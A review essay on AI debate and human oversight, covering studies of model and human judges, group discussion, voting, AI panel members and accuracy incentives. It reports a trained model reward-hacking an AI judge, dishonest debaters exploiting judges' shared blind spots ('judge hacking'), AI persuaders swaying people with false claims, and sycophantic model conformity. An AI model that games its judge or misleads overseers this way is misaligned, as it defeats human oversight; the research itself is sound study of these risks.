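Much of the newer research replaces the human judge with a small language model that supervises a larger one. This is cheaper, but the results may not apply to people. When Rahman and colleagues showed GPT-4o the debates their human judges had read, it agreed with the humans only about two-thirds of the time.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested model judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, hiding only the answer key from them. One model proposed a solution, and a critic assessed it and was free to agree. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. This is a fairer version of consultancy because the proposer chose the solution it defended.

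In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions. The rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many right ones as before, so they had become more discerning, not just stricter. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

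Elasky and colleagues trace this split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. This explanation is promising but needs more testing, because it rests on only five pairings. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the two conditions, because in every pairing either both held or neither did.

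Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. One independent critique would therefore have been nearly as good and used fewer resources.

In another set of experiments with model judges, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the proposed answers worked at least as well as either procedure. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to approve whichever argument sounded plausible, and reading a debate made this worse. Human judges in the story experiments could not make this mistake, because one of the two answers was always right. Someone reading real AI-written arguments has no such guarantee, and may assume that one of two bad arguments must be right.

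### A rival case or extra information?

A debate gives a judge both an opposing argument and facts she didn't have. If it helps mainly because of the facts, it helps less when the judge already has the whole text.

In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, the selected passages helped judges, but arguments built on the same passages did not help them any further. However, judges had only 90 seconds, which is little time to weigh two arguments, and a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

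Michael and colleagues found that judges did better in debates than in consultancies, even though they saw only 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. Human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters did, and their sessions lasted longer, so the amount of information can't explain the gain. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A rival debater has a strong reason to quote evidence that the other side would rather leave out. The gain therefore seems to have come largely from information that only an opponent would have volunteered.

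The same explanation fits the COVID-19 experiment. A judge with one consultant could not know what it had left out, but a second consultant could tell her. The explanation also fits the study by Costello and colleagues, in which the rebuttal that undid false beliefs after the conspiracy conversations included facts as well as objections.

Elasky and colleagues provide the clearest case of a critic helping a judge who can already see the problem and the proposed solution. Their critics helped by pointing to something the judge could check, such as an input on which a program fails. This suggests that critics could help with arguments that have a demonstrable flaw, such as the one about Aunt Dahlia. When the flaw is a doubtful premise, the critic may have nothing checkable to point to, and no human experiment described here shows that hearing a rival case makes people more discerning then.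 Parrish and colleagues came closest to testing human judges with the full text in view, and they found no benefit.

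## Do discussion and voting help readers who have seen AI arguments?

In most debate experiments, each judge reads alone. An organisation reviewing an important piece of AI-written research would more likely give it to several people, who could discuss it or vote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied both options with people who had just read an argument between two AI systems.

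### Ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. For each topic they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten narrower pairs. The general pair on supersonic aircraft is about whether humans have built any that work reliably. In one narrower pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false statement is that it funded exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights weren't viable.

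Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated each pair. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words and could not concede. The copy with the false statement also had to argue from the false general view, so in this debate it claimed that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". This argument is plausible unless the reader remembers Concorde, a supersonic airliner.

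The experiment used 507 people recruited online. They first said which general statement they believed, and about half chose the false one. Where one side was too large, the researchers randomly removed some of its members to balance the sample, so they could see both how often a debate corrected mistaken readers and how often it misled those who had been right. Participants then chose between the two narrower statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a single debate and chose again. Since everybody had to pick a statement, general distrust of AI-written text could not raise anyone's score.

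Some participants then discussed the debate in a text chat of two to four people. A researcher coordinated the chat, posting prewritten neutral prompts and closing it after 3 to 10 minutes. Each participant then answered a third time, and the group did not have to agree.

The researchers took the true statements from sources such as NASA, but no specialists checked them. At least one of the "true" general statements, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is debatable.

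### Reading, then talking

In the discussion condition, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% when people read the debate, though this gain was not significant after correction for the number of tests. After the discussion, accuracy was 62.2% and confidence had risen from 65.8 to 71.1. Among people who read a debate and did not discuss it, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

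The published percentages also reveal how many people changed their answers at each stage:

| | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning one consultant | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Reading a debate, no discussion afterwards | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Reading a debate before talking to other people | 7 of 66 (11%) | 21 of 61 (34%) |
| Reading a debate before talking to AI models | 14 of 53 (26%) | 18 of 52 (35%) |
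| Talking to other people | 7 of 80 (9%) | 6 of 47 (13%) |

The consultant changed people's minds about equally often whether they had been right or wrong. In two of the three debate conditions, by contrast, readers were about three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to give up a right one. In the third, the gain was only four points. Across all 324 debate readers, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Ten points is probably a better estimate of a debate's effect than the headline figure of sixteen, which came from a group that happened to start well below 50%.

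Only 13 of the 127 people changed their answer during the discussions, and seven of them changed it for the worse. Even if each person's change were independent of the others', the true average effect could be anywhere from a loss of about six points to a gain of about five. A small benefit is therefore possible, but not one close to the large gains that groups make on logic puzzles.

The questions may explain the difference. Someone who remembers a fact about Concorde can tell the group but can't prove it, and an AI debater has just denied it with complete confidence. Participants had also agreed not to look anything up, and they had all read the same short debate, so they had little to share besides what they already knew. These conditions are reasonably close to those of reviewers who can't verify a factual claim, but not to those of reviewers looking for a reasoning error, which one reviewer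 could demonstrate to the others.

The rise in confidence is still a problem. After these discussions, participants were more confident but were not right more often. A manager who receives a panel's report sees how confident its members are and may take this as a sign of how good their judgement is.

### Counting votes

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that five readers judge an argument independently, and that each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least three of them are right is

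10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, exactly four and all five readers are right. They add up to 68%, so the majority is right more often than any one reader. With 101 such readers, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

If each reader has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right just 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. Voting exaggerates whichever way readers already lean, so it helps when most of them judge an argument correctly and hurts when the argument fools most of them.

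Carro and colleagues report that voting produced the largest gains of any group procedure they examined. They calculated the votes from their existing data, sorting 216 people who had read debates in the conditions above into 72 trios whose members had seen the same debate, then working out how each trio would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of trios before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the reader's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

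A gain of 19 points looks far better than the discussion's loss of one. But it measures what happened between a vote before the debate and a vote after it, so most of it comes from reading the debate. Among the 216 individuals, 43 corrected a wrong answer and 15 gave up a right one, a net gain of 13 points. Voting then magnifies this gain. If each reader is right with probability p, the majority of an independent trio is right with probability

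p²(3 − 2p)

When p rises from 45% to 58%, which is also 13 points, the trio's accuracy rises from 43% to 62%. Carro and colleagues found almost exactly these figures.

Comparing trios with individuals at the same stage gives a better measure of what voting adds. After reading, 59% of individuals and 62.5% of trios in the three debate conditions were right. Voting may therefore have added about four percentage points, roughly what the formula predicts.

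The experiment doesn't show that voting beats discussion. People were right 62.2% of the time after discussion, almost the same as the 62.5% for trios that voted. Weighting votes by confidence got two more of the 72 trios right, but it had also done so before anyone read a debate. With only 72 trios, the margin of error is about 11 points either way. The discussion figure also counts people, while the voting figure counts groups. If the discussion groups had voted at the end, their majorities might also have done better than their average member. To test whether voting works better, researchers would need to collect private votes from the same groups before and after a discussion and score both sets the same way.

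Voting does have the advantage of being cheap. It takes a few seconds per reader, and it doesn't make anybody more confident without cause.

### Should confident readers count for more?

Confidence weighting can only help if confident readers are right more often, and in this experiment they were, at least after a debate. Carro and colleagues pooled the readers who had seen a debate alone with those who later discussed it among themselves. In this pooled group, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75.

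With three voters, weighting votes by confidence rarely changes the result, because a lone dissenter's confidence has to exceed the other two voters' combined. For example, a dissenter with a confidence of 90 outvotes two readers at 40 each, but not two at 50 each.

Confidence ratings are probably safer to use as weights if they are taken before a discussion rather than after it. Talking to a consultant made people much more confident but no more accurate, and talking to each other had the same effect to a lesser extent.

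Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges show how weighting votes by confidence could go wrong. The researchers told some models to start from the true general belief and others from the false one. Models with the false belief were surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. In a statistical analysis of the panels, agreeing with the assigned belief added 10 points to a model's confidence, while being right added 3.5. A human panel whose most confident members are also its most prejudiced would have the same problem.

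### An argument that fools everyone

Condorcet's calculation assumes that readers make their mistakes independently. Readers of the same AI-written text often don't, because what misleads one can easily mislead the others.

Suppose each reader has an 80% chance of judging an argument correctly on half the arguments and a 40% chance on the other half, which are more deceptive, for an average of 60%. A majority of five readers will then be right 94% of the time on the first half and 32% on the second, for an average of 63%. That is less than the 68% they would manage if all the arguments were equally hard. With 101 readers the average drops to 51%, worse than a single reader's 60%, because a group that large gets almost all of the deceptive arguments wrong. If an argument fools everybody, adding readers only adds votes for the wrong verdict.

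Gemma-3-4B, a small open model in Carro and colleagues' study, was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% of the time when it came second. If five judges shared this weakness and made their remaining mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 80% of the time when the truth came first and 13% of the time when it came second, so a dishonest debater could usually win by going first.

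Readers of one debate also share whatever the debate left out. In the story debates of Khan and colleagues, most wrong verdicts arose because the debater with the right answer performed poorly, mainly by choosing weak quotations. A second reader of the same transcript is missing the same evidence. It might be better to have the systems debate the question again for each reader, so that one poor performance doesn't mislead the whole panel. (Carro and colleagues' trios could not benefit from this, since all three members had read the same debate.)

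Training can make shared weaknesses more dangerous, because a system rewarded for persuading a judge may learn what the judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the problem. They trained models on mathematics, using such a judge to provide the rewards. A model trained without an opponent learned to exploit the judge, and its scores kept rising without a matching improvement in its mathematics. Training two models to debate each other reduced this problem.

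In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) use the term "judge hacking" for exploiting judges' errors. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might make this harder. For example, if five readers with different blind spots decide by majority vote, a dishonest argument has to exploit at least three blind spots to win, rather than the one needed to fool a single reader. If all five have the same blind spot, it only has to exploit that one.

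This is a good reason to choose reviewers who are likely to make different mistakes, such as a statistician, a philosopher and an engineer. It is less clear how well they would protect against a capable adversary, because a long report has room for several tricks, each aimed at a different reader. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a jury has to withstand the worst argument a debater could find. Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters fixed statements, so their results are about typical arguments, as they acknowledge.

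### Outnumbered judges in panels of models

Discussion can make a jury's views less diverse by the time it votes. Carro and colleagues studied this with panels of AI judges, controlling how many began with the true belief. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25% of the judges in the minority after the debate switched sides during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

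Judges in the minority did not yield mainly to better arguments. In panels of identical models, those with the true belief gave up the right answer more often than those with the false belief adopted it. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed:

| | True belief: gave up the right answer | False belief: adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, same model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
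| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, same model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The effect of mixing models was statistically clear only in the seven-judge panels. In the three-judge panels, both the difference between true and false beliefs and its reversal could be due to chance. Overall accuracy followed the same pattern. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical judges fell from 51% to 48%.

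Carro and colleagues suggest that the result for identical models could challenge the premise of AI debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the result is weak support for this because the models were acting out a belief. They were told to answer authentically from the assigned view but also to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, and different models may have resolved this conflict differently. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it is impossible to tell whether the mixture of models or the personas helped.

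Requiring panels to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Most of that drop could come from the scoring, because the researchers counted the roughly 4% of panels that failed to agree as wrong. The result may therefore not mean that forcing a jury to agree worsens its judgment.

Increasing the panel from three identical models to seven did not significantly improve accuracy, whether the panels used discussion or voting. This is what one would expect if the models made the same errors.

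### Groups that receive the same advice

An AI system's recommendation can also lead a whole group to make the same error. For *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a recommendation from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring algorithm that many American states have used. Some decided alone, while others had to agree on an answer in a chat room.

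The groups were not significantly more accurate than the individuals, but they followed the algorithm more often, whether it was right or wrong. In the chat logs, people used its recommendation as a starting point and sometimes let it settle disagreements, which may explain why. This makes decisions quicker, but a group that defers to the AI whenever its members disagree loses the main advantage of having several readers.

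Groups whose members had more varied thinking styles relied on the algorithm less but were no more accurate, so diversity may make a panel more sceptical without improving its judgement.

Groups were, however, more confident when they overruled wrong advice, and their accuracy was more equal across groups of defendants. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on algorithmic advice in child protection, cites research by Patel and colleagues (2019) in which groups with AI support made better decisions than individuals. So the findings on accuracy are mixed. A group discussing a written argument has more to examine than one given a COMPAS prediction, which comes without an argument.

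Reviewers can at least record their own verdicts before seeing the AI's conclusion, and treat a split as a reason to investigate further.

### Several small groups instead of one large one

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) found a way to combine discussion with independence. They asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Each person had 20 seconds to answer alone. Groups of five then had one minute to agree on an answer to some of the questions, and afterward everyone answered alone again.

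A single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's original guesses. But the average of three groups' answers was more accurate than the average of 15 independent guesses, and the average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual guesses. People barely improved on a second attempt at questions they had not discussed, so a second attempt alone did not explain the gain.

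Discussion made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups, so combining answers from different groups worked better than combining answers from the same one. The groups' own answers were also more accurate than those produced by any of seven simple rules for combining the original guesses. In a later laboratory experiment with 100 people, participants said they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments.

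This suggests that 15 reviewers might do better as three separate panels of five than in one large meeting. But averaging can correct estimates more easily than verdicts. If one group guesses that a tower is 200 metres high and another guesses 400, their errors can cancel out. If two groups both call a flawed argument sound, they make the same error, and averaging can't remove it. Reviewers could give probabilities instead, which would allow some errors to cancel, but a misleading argument may push all of their probabilities in the same direction.

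## What happens when an AI system takes part in the discussion?

A review group can include AI systems as ordinary members that give opinions and reasons. Carro and colleagues tried a version of this by having some people read a debate and then discuss it with AI models. An AI member might raise objections that nobody else had thought of. It might also make one side look better supported than it is, which is a worry because people often go along with a majority that is wrong.

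### Two reasons to go along with a group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was plain to see, but everybody else in the room was secretly working for Asch, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants joined them about a third of the time. (*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gives the figure as 32% for Asch's 1951 experiment, while Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, give 37%.)

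Psychologists distinguish two kinds of conformity. In informational conformity, people go along with others because the others seem likely to be right. In normative conformity, they do it to avoid standing out or to win acceptance. Asch's task was so easy that people hardly needed anyone else's opinion. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this made it reasonable to attribute the wrong answers to social pressure.

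Informational conformity is often sensible. Suppose three advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If they judge independently and all agree, the chance that they are right is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 = 93%

But if they are three copies of one system that always gives the same answer, their agreement adds no evidence, and the chance is still 70%. Someone who mistakes the copies for independent advisers will be far too confident.

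A machine can supply information, but it's less clear whether people are reluctant to disagree with one. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) cites two experiments with robots. In one, a repeat of Asch's experiment, people did not significantly conform, but in the other they did. According to Tsuchiya and Baba, people conform less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but robots have more influence when the answer is uncertain, as in judging emotions. Judging a long argument is much more like the uncertain tasks.

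### Advice from several systems at once

Tsuchiya and Baba asked 348 people in Japan to make predictions that the researchers could check against real records. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet someone again. Each participant judged 50 cases, first alone and then after seeing advice from one, three or five AI systems. These systems were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o put the reasons for their predictions into words.

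On the income task, people were right 73.7% of the time with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68% and 64%. The number of advisers made no clear difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. But with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that five advisers are worse than three. On the dating task, copying a single adviser every time would have scored 70%, which is better than the typical participant did.

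Unanimity mattered more than numbers. The table covers cases in which a participant with three advisers had at first disagreed with most of them. It gives the share of those cases in which the participant switched to the majority's answer. (The figures for wrong majorities are 100% minus the share who kept their own right answer.)

| | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split, majority right | Split, majority wrong |
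|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

People switched far more often when the advisers were unanimous. This mostly raised accuracy, because unanimous advisers were usually right. But people were almost as likely to follow unanimous advisers when they were wrong as when they were right. They relied on the agreement and got little from the advisers' explanations.

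With five advisers, a single dissenting system made people less willing to follow the other four. They switched to the majority in 38% of disagreements instead of 67% on the reoffending task, and in 42% instead of 65% on the dating task. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views for this reason. However, on the reoffending task the dissent mainly stopped people from accepting good advice. They followed correct majorities 35% of the time instead of 68%, but gave up correct answers of their own about as often as they did without the dissent.

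Most of this looks like informational conformity. Participants' average ratings of the pressure they felt from the AI were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of the nine groups, which could easily be luck. Giving the advisers names, faces and a conversational tone had no significant effect on how often people followed them. Still, a few people described something closer to what Asch found, including one who wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along."

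These advisers were deliberately varied, so their agreement carried some information. Agreement among several copies of one language model would carry less, but people might find it just as convincing.

### Outnumbered in a chat

Unlike advisers who give their opinion once, members of a group keep talking. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 British and American participants into group chats with three agents running on GPT-4o. In some chats, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In others, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. In the rest, one agent opposed the participant at the start, and the other two switched from support to opposition, one in the third round and one in the fourth. Participants each discussed a factual statement and a question of values, and reported their opinion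 and how confident they were in it before and after each round.

On factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them. The change was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations larger than when the agents changed sides gradually. Opinions changed least when only one agent disagreed. Three opponents also made people more confident early on. When agents changed sides one by one, confidence rose later, and by the end it was about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher than with a lone opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that people experience gradual agreement as accumulating evidence, even if nobody has added new evidence. On questions of value, opinion changes were smaller and less consistent. That fits informational conformity, since people have more reason to defer to others about facts than about their own preferences.

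The factual statements presumably had right answers, but Lee and Lee measured only how far people's opinions moved and how confident they felt, not whether they ended up right. Moving towards the agents' position did harm only if the agents were wrong. Three opponents can also present more arguments than one, so it's hard to attribute the effect to the agents' agreement alone, as Lee and Lee do.

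Some participants did consider whether the agents were independent. They dismissed supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the lone dissenter more seriously. Others held on to their own views more firmly because they suspected coordination when the agents repeated themselves or changed position without giving a reason. An obviously staged majority can therefore backfire, but a better-written one might not raise suspicion.

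An AI member can also influence people by how it reacts to somebody else's argument. Sasaki and Inaba had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating with an AI persuader. For three-quarters of them, a second AI system, "Yuu", joined as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts. Yuu agreed with the persuader in the third turn of some chats and never agreed in others. Among people who had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand, attitudes changed by 0.625 points more on a five-point scale when Yuu agreed than when it didn't.

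The experiment gives clearer evidence that a sceptical bystander weakens persuasion than that a persuaded one strengthens it. An unpersuaded Yuu reduced attitude change by 0.358 points, whereas neither version with a persuaded Yuu differed significantly from having no bystander. Participants did become much more receptive when Yuu gave way, but part of that jump may only have undone the effect of its earlier doubts. Participants reported how they wanted to eat in future, so there was no right answer to score, and following advice to eat balanced meals was probably good for them.

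### Mixed groups over forty rounds

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI members in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, the members paired off at random and separately described the same abstract shape, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. No description was right or wrong. The researchers wanted to know whether the group would settle on a shared description, and whose it would be.

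The all-human group scored 0.695 on a measure of how alike the final descriptions were. Compared with that group, agreement was 8% higher with 12.5% AI members, 23% lower when a third were AI, and 14.5% lower when half were. With 75% AI members, the score rose to 0.725. The two groups with strong agreement settled on quite different descriptions. People talked about a sitting rabbit when few members were AI and listed triangles and squares when many were.

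The AI members had an advantage because their descriptions were more alike than the humans' before anyone had communicated. They also changed their descriptions less from round to round, so the humans did most of the adapting. When Chen and colleagues instructed the AI members to stick to their own descriptions, the group agreed less, but the AI members had more influence over the ideas in the final descriptions.

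People were generally less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. This reluctance disappeared in the group that was 75% AI, even though people there agreed less with the final result. That looks more like compliance (going along with others) than conversion (a genuine change of belief), a distinction Lee and Lee (2026) make in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*.

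The exact percentages deserve little weight. The analyses include only three AI members where AI made up 12.5% of the group and only six humans where it made up 75%, as would be expected from a single group of 24 in each case. If there was only one group for each AI share, the differences in results may be due to the particular groups rather than the share of AI members. The results also depend heavily on which model takes part, since using a weaker model in the group that was one-third AI raised agreement from 0.534 to 0.725.

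### Keeping up with an AI member

A person who disagrees with an AI member also has to answer its arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Three were about British policy questions, which have no right answer. Each person rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion contest, professional fundraisers and debaters who had competed at world championships.

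The AI systems beat every kind of human persuader. In the first two experiments, they moved people by an average of about 14 points compared with a chat on a neutral subject. The debaters moved people six points less than the AI did, although they had chosen their issues, researched them in advance, practised and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The fundraisers also moved people about six points less. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had collected money for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7.

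To find out why, Hackenburg and colleagues coached the debaters, letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have said. They also limited some AI systems to roughly the debaters' message length and speed.

| | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
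| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much and how fast it writes, but the experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which matters more. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation, but it fits the result of the restriction.

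None of this shows that people were misled about policy, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which is more troubling. A long list of claims seems to persuade people whether or not the claims are true. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was also almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

In a live discussion, this puts the human members at a serious disadvantage. If three people and one AI system each posted one message per round, at the lengths in the table, the AI would write 294 of the 456 words, or 64%. Someone who took one minute to check each of the AI's 37 claims would need 37 minutes, but the policy conversations typically lasted 14.

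Real groups have some advantages over the people in this experiment. They can divide up the checking, and they can paste in prepared text, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not allow. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 five to ten months later, but that doesn't help a panel that votes at the end of the meeting. The number of claims the AI makes probably matters less when a dissenter can demonstrate a logical error than when she only doubts a premise, because 36 other claims won't fix the error.

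### Should the AI be a member?

The best reason to include an AI system is that it can produce many objections and has no career or friendships to protect. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, an AI devil's advocate may have made groups slightly more accurate.

A language model can still conform to a group even though it has no social fear. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) describe how models tend to agree with a user who is wrong, and how this tendency can spread from one model to another and suppress useful disagreement. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares human and AI groups on a card-selection task and finds that AI members follow their peers more closely than human members do. In AI groups, if a member followed a majority with a worse answer even once, that could erase all the group's gains from discussion. An AI member that isn't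 instructed to object may therefore repeat what most of the group already thinks.

The problem gets worse when a group has several AI members, because people in these experiments tended to treat agreement between AI systems as evidence, even though such systems may share blind spots.

Because the benefits come mostly from an AI system's objections and the risks mostly from its apparent support, a group can try to get the objections without the support. It could ask the system for the strongest objections to each step of an argument without asking for a verdict, and let only humans vote. If the group wants verdicts from several systems, Lee and Lee's proposal to show whether they share sources or memory would help members judge how much weight to give the systems' agreement.

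A lone human dissenter needs more protection than this. The group could hold AI members to human length and speed, since that removed their advantage over coached debaters. Such a limit would probably weaken good AI arguments as well as bad ones, but it would give her time to reply. The group could also let her choose one claim and require the AI to settle it before adding others, much as the debate game follows a single branch of an argument. (No experiment described here tested either rule in a group.)

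She would also benefit from an ally, because even one dissenting AI adviser made people less willing to follow the others. An AI system could look for evidence and help her prepare her case in private. She should probably present it herself, since the junior members in Lee, Hwang and colleagues' experiment felt less safe and more isolated when an AI relayed their views.

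## Do rewards for accuracy make readers more discerning?

An organisation could have readers judge an argument alone and pay them for reaching the right verdict, rather than adding discussion, debate or an AI ally. Economists have long suspected that people make many of the mistakes seen in psychology experiments because they have no reason to try hard. If readers accept flawed AI arguments for the same reason, paying them for accuracy should help them spot the flaws.

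Paying a reader can get her to read more slowly and check more steps, which helps if she can recognize the flaw once she looks. It doesn't give her knowledge or methods she lacks.

### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, offered 1,236 students in Nairobi bonuses for solving classic reasoning problems. Some could earn about $1.30 for a correct answer and others about $130, which was more than the typical student's monthly income. Students offered the larger bonus spent about 40% longer on each problem but seldom did better.

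| Correct answers | $1.30 bonus | $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball puzzle and a similar one | 38% | 48% |
| Wason's four cards, abstract version | 19% | 14% |
| Wason's four cards, about the legal drinking age | 59% | 62% |
| Base-rate problem, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Base-rate problem, in whole numbers | 25% | 33% |

Only the improvement in the first row is statistically clear. In another task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number, which pulled their estimates just as strongly when the bonus was large.

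The base-rate problem shows why trying harder may not be enough. Of women screened at 40, 1% have breast cancer. The test comes back positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 healthy women. A woman with a positive result therefore has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or about 8%. Most people guess far too high. The problem takes a minute if you know to count the healthy women who test positive, but more time and effort may not help if you don't.

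Enke and colleagues similarly conclude that the difficulty often lies in finding the right way to look at a problem. Across the tasks, students who spent an extra minute on a problem were only about one percentage point more likely to solve it. They were also very confident in their answers, averaging 6.2 out of 7 on the four-card tasks. People who think they have already solved a problem have little reason to spend more time looking for a mistake.

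On Wason's card task, discussion helped far more than larger bonuses did. Most of Moshman and Geil's small groups solved a task that hardly any of their students solved alone. For the abstract version in Nairobi, the statistics rule out a gain of more than about three points from multiplying the bonus by a hundred. The students and the versions of the task were different, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. Unlike a bonus, a colleague who sees why the 7 matters can explain it to the others.

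Money improves accuracy more on puzzles like the bat and ball, probably because the tempting answer is easy to disprove. In *Do Losses Trigger Deliberative Reasoning?*, Carpenter and Munro (2022) gave seven such puzzles to about 1,200 Americans online. One group earned $0.25 for each right answer on top of a $1 fee. A second group started with $2.75 and lost $0.25 for each wrong answer, so the same score earned the same total in both groups. A third group received only the fee. Participants learned their scores only at the end.

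Among people with no time limit, those who could earn rewards spent about 10% longer on each puzzle than those paid a flat fee, and those who could lose money spent 23% longer. Both groups also got more answers right, and the threat of losing money had about twice the effect of the chance to earn it. With a limit of 20 seconds per puzzle, the threat of losing money no longer helped.

By this reasoning, a bonus should help readers most with flaws they can find by rechecking the premises, like the one in the Aunt Dahlia argument, and least with flaws they can spot only by using a statistical idea they have never learned.

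### An assistant that was right half the time

None of these people had an AI system offering them an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, added such a system in three experiments with 1,372 people (including a small online replication of the first). Participants typed answers to seven puzzles of the bat-and-ball type, and most could choose to consult a GPT-4o chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer with a short explanation on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer with a short, confident but unsound argument on others, chosen at random.

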